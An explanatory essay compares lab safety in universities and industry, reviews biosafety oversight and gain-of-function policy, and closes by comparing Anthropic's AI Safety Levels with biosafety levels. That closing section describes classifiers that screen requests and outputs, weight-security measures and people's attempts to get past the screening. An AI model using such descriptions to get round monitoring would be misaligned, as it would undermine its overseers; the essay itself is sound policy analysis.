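Unfamiliar work does not seem to fully explain poor safety habits in universities. Industrial researchers also make new compounds, yet by their own account they seem to be more careful. UCLA's *Survey results link role of principal investigators to lab safety* (2015) describes how Imke Schröder and colleagues analysed the American responses to the 2012 survey by Nature and UCLA's safety centre, comparing 991 academic researchers with 133 in government laboratories and 120 in industry.

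In industry, 87 per cent of researchers said they consistently wore lab coats and 83 per cent eye protection. The figures were 73 and 76 per cent in government laboratories, and 66 and 61 per cent in universities. Only 18 per cent of academics said they assessed the risks of their work, compared with 43 per cent of researchers in industry. About a quarter of researchers across the three groups said they had not been trained on the hazardous materials or procedures their experiments required. Ménard and Trant point out that people tend to overstate their good behaviour in surveys, so the true figures may be worse in all three groups.

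Lab coat use is the most telling part of this comparison because wearing a coat is no harder for a new reaction than for an old one. The difference must therefore come from something other than novelty, such as whether a manager insists on coats. Industrial researchers did better on risk assessment, where novelty could matter, even though they face it too. The survey had only 120 industrial respondents, who chose to take part, so it can't measure the gap precisely.

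Companies also seem to plan new work differently from universities. The chemical company Dow quoted a recruit who had never before seen a "culture of actively writing procedures BEFORE experiments" (Dow (2019)). Dow chose the quotation for a presentation about its own programme for universities, but a survey of chemistry and chemical engineering groups at five universities gives it some support (Ezenwa, Talpade and colleagues (2022), *Toward Improved Safety Culture in Academic and Industrial Chemical Laboratories*). Of those who answered, 23 of 25 had standard operating procedures for critical equipment and hazardous work, but only 18 of 26 had a process for reviewing new or changed experiments. Most of the groups contacted did not reply, and those that did were probably more interested in safety than average.

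Industry has other advantages. Many academic researchers leave after a few years, and AIChE's *Translating Industrial Lab Safety Practices to Academia* notes that groups without an experienced core have difficulty keeping knowledge of safe practice. Industrial research may also be narrower, with more work on families of compounds the company already understands. A commenter on Chemjobber's blog argued that we should count injuries per unique reaction, which might make universities look better, but nobody has those numbers.

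### Are university laboratories really eleven times as dangerous?

People often say that academic researchers are eleven times as likely to be hurt as industrial ones. The figure comes from a May 2013 letter to Chemical & Engineering News by William Banholzer, a senior Dow executive, and executives from Dow Corning and DuPont. They attributed it to OSHA statistics and called the facts "unequivocal".

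Backus (2016), in *Source of the OSHA statement*, a message to a mailing list for chemical safety specialists, recalls asking Banholzer how he had calculated the figure. Banholzer had divided the injury rate for the whole college and university sector, including groundskeepers and kitchen staff, by the rate for Dow alone, one of the safest companies in its industry. The figure therefore did not compare laboratories. Backus told Banholzer that by the same reasoning his co-signers' companies, DuPont and Corning, would have rates three to five times that of an "industrial lab".

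Dow had published a similar comparison the year before, when it started a safety partnership with three universities. *Dow Chemical lab safety outreach* (Stuart, 2012) quotes it as 2.2 injuries per 100 workers at universities and 0.33 at Dow, a ratio of about 6.7, with a warning that the numbers were not specific to laboratories. The letter six months later gave a larger ratio and no warning. Jyllian Kemsley, an editor at the magazine, first saw the letter in print and immediately questioned the figure. Dow told her that its research laboratories had about the same injury rate as the company as a whole (Kemsley, 2016, writing on the same list), which makes Dow's half of the comparison more reasonable but doesn't fix the problem with the university half.

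In August 2016, after the statistic had been circulating for three years, the magazine added a note calling it inaccurate. *There are no available national statistics about injury and illness rates* (Chemjobber, 2016) reprinted the note. People may have believed the statistic partly because similar claims were already familiar. James Kaufman, who runs the Laboratory Safety Institute, had long said that academic laboratories had at least ten times as many accidents, and a standard handbook had printed an estimate of 10 to 50 times in 1995. Kaufman told Backus that he had based his estimates on surveys of a few chemistry departments in the 1980s.

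A university-wide accident rate can be misleading about laboratory safety. UCLA staff reported roughly 1,300 accidents a year, but only about 8 per cent happened in laboratories, according to *Analyzing academic laboratory accidents to prevent accidents* (Merlic, 2018). The chemistry department's laboratory accident rate averaged 0.8 per cent a year over fourteen years, compared with 2.8 per cent in Californian chemical manufacturing. That doesn't show that universities are safer, because factory work isn't research and Merlic was describing his own university.

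The opposite claim is no better supported. Ashbrook (2015), in *Laboratory Injury Rate Reference*, counted 18 American laboratory deaths over ten years on a memorial list, only four of them at universities. We can't compare the risks without knowing how many people work in each kind of laboratory and how complete the list is.

Banholzer replied to Backus that most universities leave injured students out of their figures, which is a fair objection, and he still maintained in Undark's *Warning* (2016) that university laboratories are less safe. Mike Wright, the head of safety at the United Steelworkers, which represents staff in both kinds of laboratory, also thought industry was "way ahead" on training and hazard identification. But he said there was no evidence for the figure of eleven, and that both sides have reasons to under-report (Alnajjar (2016) and others, on the same list). Industrial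 laboratories are plausibly safer, given their habits, but nobody knows by how much.

### Planning an experiment nobody has done before

Researchers can use some safety methods without knowing the steps in advance. A hazard analysis, which *Safe Science* recommends, lists what could go wrong in an experiment and what the researcher will do about it. A scale limit caps the amount of material, so a wrong guess does less damage. A stop point is a result, agreed on beforehand, at which the researcher will stop and talk to someone before continuing.

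Suppose a doctoral student plans to dissolve two compounds in tetrahydrofuran, a common solvent that boils at 66°C, and combine them to make a molecule that nobody has made before. She first collects what is known. The companies that Ezenwa and colleagues surveyed gather data on how flammable, toxic and reactive each chemical is, whether the chemicals are compatible with each other and the container, how much heat the reaction gives off, and whether anything decomposes when heated.

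A chemist making a new compound can find most of the hazard data on her starting materials, but not on the product. Published recipes for similar reactions may not help much with hazards. Ménard and Trant cite a study of 11 dangerous compounds, including tert-butyllithium, which found 107 mentions of them in journal articles and only one article that gave a warning, so she should not take the absence of a warning as evidence that a reaction is safe.

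Next she estimates the heat. Suppose the most similar known reactions release about 100 kilojoules per mole. If she uses 10 millimoles of each compound in 10 grams of solvent, the reaction will release about 1,000 joules. It takes about 1.7 joules to warm a gram of this solvent by 1°C, so if no heat escaped and we ignore the mass of the compounds, the temperature would rise by

1,000 ÷ (10 × 1.7) ≈ 59°C.

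Starting from 20°C, the mixture would reach its boiling point. With ten times as much solvent, the temperature would rise by only about 6°C. She could also add one compound slowly, so the heat escapes between drops, and keep the flask in an ice bath.

A successful small experiment does not prove that a large one is safe. With 1 millimole in 1 gram of solvent, the calculated temperature rise is still 59°C, but a tiny flask loses heat so quickly that she might notice only a little warmth. If she later makes a hundred times as much in a flask of the same shape, each gram of liquid has only about a fifth as much surface through which to lose heat, and the same recipe could boil over. Researchers therefore have to repeat the hazard analysis when the scale changes.

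Then she asks "what if?" about each step. If the stirrer stops, unreacted material could build up and react all at once, so she will stop adding more until the stirrer is working again. If the reaction produces gas, a sealed flask could burst, so she will leave it vented. The product might explode when dry, so she limits the first batch to 1 millimole, or much less if similar molecules are known explosives. She also keeps it in solution until a colleague has heated a few milligrams in a calorimeter to see whether it suddenly gives off heat.

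She also writes down her stop points. She will stop adding the second compound if the temperature passes 30°C or an unexpected gas or solid appears. If the temperature keeps rising after she stops, she will close the front of the fume hood, move away, warn the others in the room and call for help. Deciding this beforehand is important because people's instinct is to save the experiment. Merlic describes a UCLA student who was seriously injured when a faulty hotplate overheated a pressurised reactor. It was the third injury in recent years to a University of California student trying to fix a runaway experiment.

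Before she starts, she shows the plan to her PI or an experienced colleague, who may know something about these compounds that she doesn't. After the experiment, she compares the results with her predictions. If the mixture warmed more than expected, her estimate of the heat was probably wrong, and she needs to correct it before making a larger batch. She doesn't need approval for each drop, but she has to repeat the analysis before increasing the scale or changing a reagent.

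Some of the earlier accidents had obvious stop points beforehand, such as the ignition of the small tank in Hawaii and the unexpected measurements that led Wetterhahn to order dimethylmercury.

Hazard analysis also has weaknesses. It takes time, and it depends on somebody in the group knowing enough chemistry to ask the right questions. No study like the Ontario one has tested whether it reduces injuries. Ezenwa and colleagues found that one of the things industrial laboratories most wanted was software that would automate the process with ready-made templates. This would save time and stop people forgetting common hazards. But a template for every experiment is close to a checklist, and researchers may fill it in with whatever they wrote last time.

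## Which kinds of oversight work in research laboratories?

A hazard analysis catches more mistakes when someone outside the research group also reads it. Universities and governments arrange outside review in several ways, which differ in when the reviewer looks at the work and whether the reviewer can stop it.

| Form of oversight | When it acts | Who can stop the work |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional biosafety committee | Before certain experiments begin | The committee, by refusing approval |
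| Select agent registration and inspection | Before a laboratory obtains the agent, then at inspections | CDC or USDA, by suspending or revoking the registration |
| Independent safety regulator, as in Britain | At inspections and after accidents | The regulator's inspectors |
| Accreditation | When a laboratory applies, then at renewal | Nobody directly, though the accreditor can withdraw its certificate |
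| Engineered barriers | All the time | Nobody, because the barrier contains the hazard while the work continues |

There seem to be no good comparisons of accident rates under different kinds of oversight. Most of the evidence comes from inquiries into single accidents, audits of the overseers, and expert judgement.

### Committees that review experiments in advance

Under the current NIH Guidelines, the kind of genetic experiment determines how much review it gets. Kennesaw State University's *Classification Summary Page for NIH Guidelines* (2021) lists six classes. In the most restricted class, the director of NIH and the local committee must both approve the experiment. In a larger class, only the committee must approve it before it begins. Scientists can start some lower-risk experiments when they notify the committee, and others are exempt. The Guidelines don't cover work with unmodified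 pathogens, so they don't require anyone to check a plan to grow ordinary *Salmonella*, the most common cause of laboratory infection in the review by Blacksell and colleagues.

Most members of an institutional biosafety committee work for the institution whose research they review, though at least two must have no other connection with it. NIH's *Tool for the Self-Assessment of the Institutional Biosafety Committee* (2009) explains that members may not help review a project in which they have a personal or financial interest, except to provide information. This rule deals with the obvious conflicts, but members still review the work of colleagues who may later review theirs.

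A committee reviews a plan, so it can catch mistakes that are visible in the plan, such as CDC's use of the *Brucella* method on anthrax. It probably would not have prevented the bird flu mix-up, in which a scientist rushed a task at the bench. After a committee approves an experiment, it won't know about later shortcuts unless somebody watches the work or reports them.

The evidence that committees prevent accidents is mostly expert opinion. ABSA International (2026), the biosafety profession's main association, surveyed its field in 2025 and 2026 about what the rules should cover and how to simplify oversight of low-risk research. It used the answers to advise NIH, which also held six regional listening sessions before drafting its new policy. The people consulted know the work well, but many of them run the oversight programmes, and nobody measured whether projects that went through a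 committee had fewer accidents than those that did not.

NIH's draft policy of August 2026 would require committee review of research with unmodified disease-causing microbes, and would apply to privately funded research at any institution that receives NIH money. CITI Program's *Draft NIH Biosafety Policy* describes three tiers of review. NIH and the committee would both have to approve work with a new agent that has no established risk group or recommended containment level. The full committee would review most other research. One or a few members could approve lower-risk work on the committee's behalf, which the current rules forbid.

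NIH includes unmodified Risk Group 2 agents in this lowest tier, so a single committee member could approve work with ordinary *Salmonella*. That is light oversight for a microbe that infects so many laboratory workers, but it is more than the Guidelines require now. The draft would relax other rules. A committee now needs NIH's permission to lower the containment level for any project, but the draft would require it only for the first request involving an agent in Risk Groups 3 or 4.

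The draft's provisions on reporting may have opposite effects on people's willingness to report. Institutions would have to post all their final incident reports on a public website for at least five years, including reports of minor incidents that they don't have to report to NIH. This would let outsiders examine an institution's record, but it could also make people reluctant to report, as many at CDC were in 2014. The draft would also set up a national centre to collect confidential reports of near misses. NIH would not use these reports for enforcement or funding decisions unless the incident had led to an infection or an environmental release. Researchers may trust the confidential channel more, but using it would be voluntary.

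### What auditors found in the select agent programme

Select agent inspectors have more power over a laboratory than a biosafety committee does. They can require a corrective plan, suspend or revoke a registration, or refer a violation for investigation. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has examined the programme repeatedly in a series of reports titled *High-Containment Laboratories*. In 2009, GAO observed that parts of federal oversight depended on laboratories monitoring themselves and reporting their own incidents. It also noted that nobody had evaluated the cost or effectiveness of the schemes for vetting staff for insider threats.

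In July 2014, days after CDC halted its own shipments, GAO described oversight of high-containment laboratories as fragmented and self-policing, according to Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says*. The number of these laboratories had grown since the 1990s as agencies pursued their own missions with money Congress approved. No federal body was responsible for planning or overseeing the laboratories as a whole.

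GAO then looked at inactivation, the step that had failed at CDC and Dugway. The select agent programme told the auditors that 10 incidents of incomplete inactivation had occurred between 2003 and 2015. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016) identified 11 more. The programme had missed these mainly because laboratories did not have to identify this kind of failure on its reporting form. Laboratories also disagreed about what counted as a validated method, and there was little federal guidance on the question. The total was at least 21, but GAO considered the true number unknown.

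GAO also found uneven enforcement. The programme had referred inactivation failures at various laboratories for investigation, but not two in 2014 at laboratories of the health department, which includes CDC. GAO blamed the lack of written criteria for referrals. Two cases are too few to prove favouritism, but they show why it matters who employs the inspectors.

GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017) reported that the US select agent programme was not structurally independent of some of the 276 laboratories it oversaw, because the two agencies that run it, CDC and USDA's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), also own laboratories that work with select agents. Some experts and laboratory staff doubted that inspections were aimed at the most dangerous activities, because the programme had never formally worked out which activities those were.

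Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. needs to improve oversight of labs handling dangerous pathogens* also reported from the same audit that heavy workloads delayed inspection reports and drove staff away. It added that an APHIS expert on physical security had been asked to inspect ventilation systems, which are one of the main things that keep airborne pathogens inside a building.

GAO lists all 11 of its 2017 recommendations, and all of those on inactivation from 2016, as carried out. The most useful changes seem to be these:

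- Since late 2017 the incident form has included "inactivation failure" as a type of incident.
- The programme adopted a definition of inactivation and guidance on validating it in 2017, and the biosafety manual for American laboratories gained an appendix on the subject in 2020.
- Written criteria now connect the severity of a violation to the possible penalties.
- APHIS leads the inspections of CDC's laboratories, and CDC leads those of APHIS's.

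An agreement between the agencies already divided the inspections this way, and the 2017 procedure was meant to make sure they followed it. The arrangement is better than self-inspection, but each agency still inspects a partner that will inspect it in return. The programme also hired outside reviewers, who made eight further recommendations in 2019. Only Congress could create an independent agency, and without one there were limits to how independent the inspections could become.

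Even when GAO counts a recommendation as carried out, the problem behind it can also remain. GAO had asked the two departments to help close gaps in the science of inactivation, and it closed that recommendation after officials had set up a working group, held meetings and drafted a road map of what still needed research. GAO also asked the programme to identify its riskiest activities, and the programme instead scored whole organisations on their size, the agents they hold and their past violations. The scores probably help the programme choose better where to inspect, but they would not show when a laboratory with a good record was trying an unfamiliar method for the first time, as CDC's anthrax team did.

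We can't tell from the number of reported incidents whether these reforms worked, because the new form should itself produce more reports. None of the audits measured whether fewer live pathogens leave containment by mistake.

### Regulators outside the research system, and accreditation

In Britain, the Health and Safety Executive, an independent agency, oversees laboratories that work with pathogens. It doesn't fund research or run a research programme that depends on the laboratories' results. If its inspectors see a risk of serious injury, they can order the work to stop immediately.

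According to GAO, regulators in Britain and Canada concentrate on biological safety because accidents prompted oversight there. They also cover all potentially hazardous pathogens instead of a list of the worst, so the British regulator would cover *Salmonella* as well as anthrax. The American select agent rules have a different origin, which may partly explain the emphasis on rule-breaking that outside experts noticed at CDC.

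These are good arguments for the British model, but they are not evidence that it produces better results. GAO chose Britain and Canada because their approaches differed from the American one, not because their laboratories had fewer accidents. Canada's published exposure reports don't settle the question either, because Canada counts incidents with many more pathogens than the US programme does.

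An independent regulator also has to know enough about the science. CDC's researchers complained that their own safety office didn't, and a national inspector who visits hundreds of organisations can't be an expert in all their work. An inspector is therefore probably more useful for checking that a laboratory has competent review, maintained equipment and honest records than for predicting what a new experiment will do.

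A laboratory seeking accreditation asks an outside body to compare it with a published standard and award a certificate that lasts for a fixed time. The process can make an organisation write down who is responsible for what, and preparing for the visit may reveal problems. But the laboratory usually knows when the assessors are coming, as Dugway did with its government inspectors. Losing a certificate stops work only if a funder, customer or regulator requires one. Accreditation is better suited to routine testing, where a standard can specify the correct method, than to experiments that nobody has done before.

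### Barriers that don't depend on careful people

A safety cabinet protects tired workers as well as alert ones, if they work inside it. The clearest evidence for relying on equipment is the case of CDC's mislabelled bird flu virus, which people were already handling at high containment because of a USDA rule. The decline in infections from mouth pipetting may be another example, since laboratories gained other ways to draw up liquid, although training and bans probably helped too.

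Engineered barriers still depend on people, but at different times and places. Somebody has to choose the containment level, maintain the pipes and keep the door shut. In the Birmingham smallpox laboratory, a self-closing airlock would have been more reliable than reminding staff about the door. At Pirbright, the barrier failed because nobody had repaired it.

Equipment also doesn't protect people when staff take a pathogen out of containment because they believe it is dead. This happened in the inactivation failures, and better-built rooms would not have prevented any of them. Inactivation requires a validated method and an independent check that the method suits the organism.

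### Gain-of-function research: reviewing an experiment before it happens

Critics of gain-of-function research object to making a pathogen more dangerous at all, even to study it, so laboratory inspections alone cannot settle the dispute. The US government has therefore tried to decide in advance which experiments should take place, and has changed its method several times.

In 2011, two groups announced that they had made H5N1 bird flu able to pass between mammals. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* describes how flu researchers then voluntarily stopped this work until January 2013, and how the government issued new rules for funding and reviewing it a month later. The pause showed that scientists could stop without a law, as they had before Asilomar, but it bound only those who chose to join, and they decided when it ended.

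In October 2014, after accidents at its own laboratories that summer, the government paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. MERS is a respiratory disease caused by a relative of the SARS virus. None of the accidents had involved such an experiment, but they showed that leading laboratories made containment mistakes, which weakened the argument that good laboratories could be trusted with any experiment.

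The funding pause lasted until December 2017. Under a new framework, a health department panel then had to review proposals that might create an enhanced pandemic pathogen before NIH could fund them. This depended on somebody recognising that a project needed the panel's review. In 2022, NIH rebuked Boston University for not seeking permission for an experiment that altered the COVID-19 virus. Genetic Literacy Project's *COVID research transparency* (2022) points out that the altered virus was less lethal in mice than the original, contrary to the headlines. The dispute nevertheless showed that a university and its funder could disagree, even after an experiment was finished, about whether it had needed review.

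A May 2024 policy was meant to make this clearer. It combined the pandemic pathogen reviews with the rules for "dual-use" research, whose results could help someone make a weapon, and required special review for more studies. University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) noted that the policy was narrower than a 2023 proposal. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted stricter controls, gave it an A minus. He was disappointed that the government would not give the public detailed information about the risky research, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2024).

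That policy was barely tried. In May 2025, as it was due to take effect, an executive order directed agencies to replace it and suspended federally funded research that might count as dangerous gain-of-function work. The order's deadlines passed without a new policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH as a contractor and wanted tighter rules, told Reason (2025) that this was "very disappointing".

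The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came in July 2026, more than a year after the order. It lists seven outcomes, including making an agent more harmful, more transmissible, resistant to treatment or able to infect new hosts. Federal agencies may not fund an experiment if it is meant to produce one of these outcomes, or has a substantial risk of doing so, and could cause serious harm to society. If an experiment merely has the potential to produce such an outcome, agencies may fund it after a single independent review body concludes that it falls outside the ban.

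The PI first decides, and attests in writing, whether the proposal is covered. A local review group of at least five experts without conflicts of interest then helps assess doubtful cases. If a funded project unexpectedly turns into something that may be prohibited, the PI must stop immediately and tell the institution and the funder within 24 hours. A scientist or institution that fails to recognise or report it can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

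Under the ban, a university can still do the prohibited work with private money, although it must report the work to its main federal funder each year. The policy only encourages organisations without federal funding to follow similar procedures, and it acknowledges that stopping all such research in the United States would take a new law. Research done purely on computers is also mostly allowed, even when its purpose is to design a new biological agent, but the rules apply once somebody proposes to make the agent.

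Agencies had until 17 November 2026 to issue guidance under one section of the policy, and until January 2027 under another. The 2025 suspension continues until they have issued the guidance and the review body is running.

### What virologists and their critics disagree about

Many microbiologists think the new definitions are too broad. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) warned that shutting down the categories of research the policy describes would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should invest in facilities and training to do the work safely. Experts in infectious disease and biosafety made similar points in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026).

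For example, researchers often adapt a human virus to grow in mice to test drugs and vaccines. This changes which animals the virus can infect, one of the seven listed outcomes. The project is covered only if it could also do serious harm to society, and reasonable virologists might disagree about that. A cautious university may avoid the experiment, especially when a wrong answer could cost it five years of funding.

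Critics of gain-of-function research reply that a fixed list of pathogens will always miss something. For this reason, Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has campaigned against the riskiest experiments, welcomed case-by-case review of doubtful projects in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*. He also welcomed the bans on repeating the bird flu experiments, recreating the 1918 influenza virus and building mirror organisms, which are hypothetical microbes made from mirror images of natural molecules. Critics like him do not think better training answers their main objection, which is that even a well-run laboratory can have an accident and an enhanced virus might spread around the world.

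Lipsitch, who favours tighter control, thought that agencies could apply the policy in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Replacing a list of pathogens with a judgement about risk makes it harder to evade the rule by choosing an unlisted one, but two honest reviewers may reach different answers about the same experiment.

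Neither side can settle the argument with measurements, so both rely on expert estimates. Few viruses have been enhanced and none is confirmed to have caused a pandemic, so there is too little data to calculate how often such work would lead to disaster. The benefits are also hard to measure, because nobody can say which vaccine would have been late without a particular experiment. People who assign even a small probability to a laboratory-made pandemic can reasonably conclude that the expected harm outweighs most scientific benefits, while virologists who consider a particular experiment necessary to prepare for a natural pandemic can reach the opposite conclusion.

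The policy could provide some evidence on the narrower question of how often scientists misjudge the danger of their own experiments. Each year, the independent body may audit up to a quarter of the proposals that PIs have declared to be outside the rules. It must publish an annual report on its recommendations, but it need not publish the audit results, which would give us a first measure of these misjudgments.

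## What have AI developers borrowed from biosafety?

AI developers have borrowed the idea of numbered safety levels from biology laboratories. The dispute over gain-of-function research has also spread to AI, because some tests of AI models deliberately bring out the abilities people worry about.

### Early proposals

By 2019, software could generate convincing faces and imitate a person's voice, and criminals had begun to use it. In *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research*, Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019) asked what machine learning researchers could learn from fields that already manage dangerous work. Their examples from biosafety were written procedures, a safety officer inside the laboratory, training, building design, outside audits, a scale of safety levels, and bodies such as the CDC that define the levels.

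They did not claim that machine learning should copy all of this, and they left it to others to find out which practices work. They warned that a field can have such rules without following them consistently or benefiting from them. The accident record supports their caution. For example, they wrote that audits usually come at random times, but the inspectors at Dugway announced their visits.

Their list leaves out the risk assessment at the centre of the American biosafety manual. They also applied biosafety to deliberate misuse, which biologists would treat as a biosecurity problem. Anthropic's levels later had much the same emphasis on misuse.

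Ovadya and Whittlestone also explained why restricting research might fail. Progress often comes in small steps, so it is hard to say which one is dangerous. A whole field's goal may be open to abuse. For example, a program that talks convincingly can support people or manipulate them. If some researchers hold back, "defectors" may gain a competitive edge. Anthropic gave a similar reason when it weakened its policy seven years later.

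### How Anthropic's AI Safety Levels work

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, first suggested that developers adopt what are now called responsible scaling policies. Scaling means making models more capable, through more computing power or better methods. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023 and, in remarks for the UK's AI safety summit that year, said it was the first major AI company to do so.

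Anthropic (2023) modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASL) "loosely" on the US biosafety levels. Each level adds safeguards to those of the level below. The policy that defines the levels covers only catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it.

| Level in 2023 | What the model can do | Main safeguards |
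|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Obviously cannot cause a catastrophe, like a program that only plays chess | None |
| ASL-2 | Shows early signs of dangerous abilities, but too unreliably to be useful | Protect the model from opportunistic thieves, train it to refuse harmful requests and test it for signs of ASL-3 |
| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or can act on its own to a limited extent | Make theft unlikely by criminals and expensive for states, and let experts try hard to misuse the model before release |
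| ASL-4 and above | Not yet defined | To follow later |

Each entry in the middle column is a threshold. If a model crossed one, Anthropic needed the safeguards for that level. If they weren't ready, the company promised to stop training more capable models or delay releasing them. It planned to test models during training and leave a margin, so that it would have warning before a model reached the next level.

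Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now describes the level's threshold for biological weapons as a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon with the potential for catastrophic damage. Under the 2023 policy, testers compared the model's help with what people could already get from search engines and textbooks. They also had to count abilities that appeared only after extra training, if that training cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original.

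Anthropic (2026) reports that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can't make a strong case that the risk is low. Passing these tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. The company supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. When it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the stricter safeguards. Biologists take the same precaution when they handle an unfamiliar relative of a BSL-4 virus at BSL-4.

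Anthropic described its planned safeguards in October 2024. If a user asks for help making a dangerous bacterium, one program checks the request and can block it, and another scores the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off. Later, a cheap AI model might scan conversations and pass suspicious ones to a stronger model. If somebody finds a wording that gets past the checks, staff retrain the checks. Separate controls protect the weights, the numerical settings that make up a trained model. More than one person must approve access, and fake weights act as bait for intruders.

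In the same month, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported a few lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out standard techniques for getting the best performance from a model, which could make the model look less capable than it was. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. It then lengthened the interval between full tests from three months to six because the shorter interval had led to rushed work. The change may have been sensible, but a laboratory registered for select agents can't set its own inspection timetable.

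Anthropic changed other parts of the scheme as it approached ASL-3. In 2023 it had promised to define the tests for ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model. It withdrew that promise in March 2025, two months before activating ASL-3, because it had found that dangerous abilities do not fall into discrete levels. In May 2025 it also decided that ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model, arguing that weapon makers were more likely to get unguarded access by tricking the model than by stealing it.

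Within a few months of the 2023 policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks that Anthropic calls broadly similar. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI publication, describes such frameworks as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union.

### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company's answers to the British government, called the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still included the commitment, promising not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the commitment with weaker conditions.

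Anthropic gave three reasons. Its tests had not shown clearly whether models had crossed the thresholds, which made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act. American politics had turned against regulation. And the company might be unable to meet the requirements for later levels alone; it cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic also argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

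The company kept its ASL-3 safeguards, the thresholds, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the channel for staff to report violations anonymously. It also began publishing risk reports on its models every three to six months, along with safety goals that it describes as public but not binding. It now distinguishes between what it will do itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do.

Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations involving models that could greatly speed up AI research. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can argue convincingly that the model is safe, in which case Anthropic must match their precautions. In an April update, it added that it remained free to pause at other times.

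The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. That seems fair, because the old promise would have mattered most at the levels Anthropic now expected to find hardest. In the company's defence, it could have kept the promise on paper by defining ASL-4 loosely enough to meet easily, and it explained publicly why it didn't.

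By July 2026 the policy had reached version 3.4, which revised the threshold for AI that automates AI research. A company crosses this threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI appears to have doubled the pace of progress. For example, if developers normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency with which they use it each year, they gain ninefold, and doubling the pace would mean gaining 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. Anthropic said it would not count the threshold as crossed if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if AI was doing much of the work. It admitted that the threshold had been difficult to define.

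In November, Anthropic and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, assessed this kind of risk differently within a few days of each other. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's August report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

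On 10 November, Anthropic told investors in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold for doubling the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which the company based this claim on what it expected from future models, not on what it had seen from current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. But the policy's strictest duties apply when a particular model crosses the threshold, so the definitions leave it unclear whether the announcement brought those duties into force.

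At the end of the month, the company said it had postponed the start of training for its next major model from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company wanted to improve security and alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches human values) and was moving more than 100 extra employees to this work. Chief executive Dario Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The company can evidently slow down without a binding promise, but it itself chose the safety standard and the length of the delay.

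### Does a safety level suit an AI model?

An institution chooses a biosafety level for a project before the work starts, but it can't redefine BSL-3 if that level is inconvenient. Anthropic, by contrast, defines its own safety levels, designs the tests, interprets the results and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. Under the current policy, its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve each risk report, and its board approves changes to the policy.

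Virologists also usually know a good deal about a virus before they ask for permission to grow it, whereas an AI developer finds out what a model can do after training it, though tests during training give some warning. In this respect the developer is more like the Canadian laboratories whose staff identified a dangerous organism only after handling it. Anthropic acknowledged part of this problem in 2023, when it said it would be "building the airplane while flying it" because its own higher safety levels were for systems nobody had built, while the highest biosafety levels cover pathogens that already exist.

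Biologists also have more experience with their safeguards. Engineers can measure whether a safety cabinet draws air inwards, and bacteria don't try to find a way round it. People do try to get round the programs that screen requests to an AI model, and a trick that works once can spread quickly. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that showing a model was safe at higher safety levels might require research breakthroughs. Biologists don't always test their safeguards, as the failed inactivation of anthrax and SARS virus showed, but they usually have an established way to do so.

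Most of ASL-3 is closer to biosecurity than to biosafety. The controls on access to model weights and the vetting of partners who need looser restrictions resemble the select agent rules, which require background checks and registration. These ASL-3 measures would do little to prevent a model from causing harm by mistake while the company's own staff were using it.

The early recombinant DNA rules may be a better parallel than today's biosafety levels, because the scientists at Asilomar were also proposing precautions for experiments nobody had done. But NIH could require its grantees to follow those rules, and private AI developers don't rely on government funding in the same way.

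In its 2026 rewrite, Anthropic decided that fixed lists of controls for future levels were "overly rigid", and it now asks developers to argue that a particular system is safe. This brings Anthropic closer to biosafety practice in one respect, because biosafety also relies on assessing each project. An argument is harder for outsiders to check than a list, so it matters more who reviews it.

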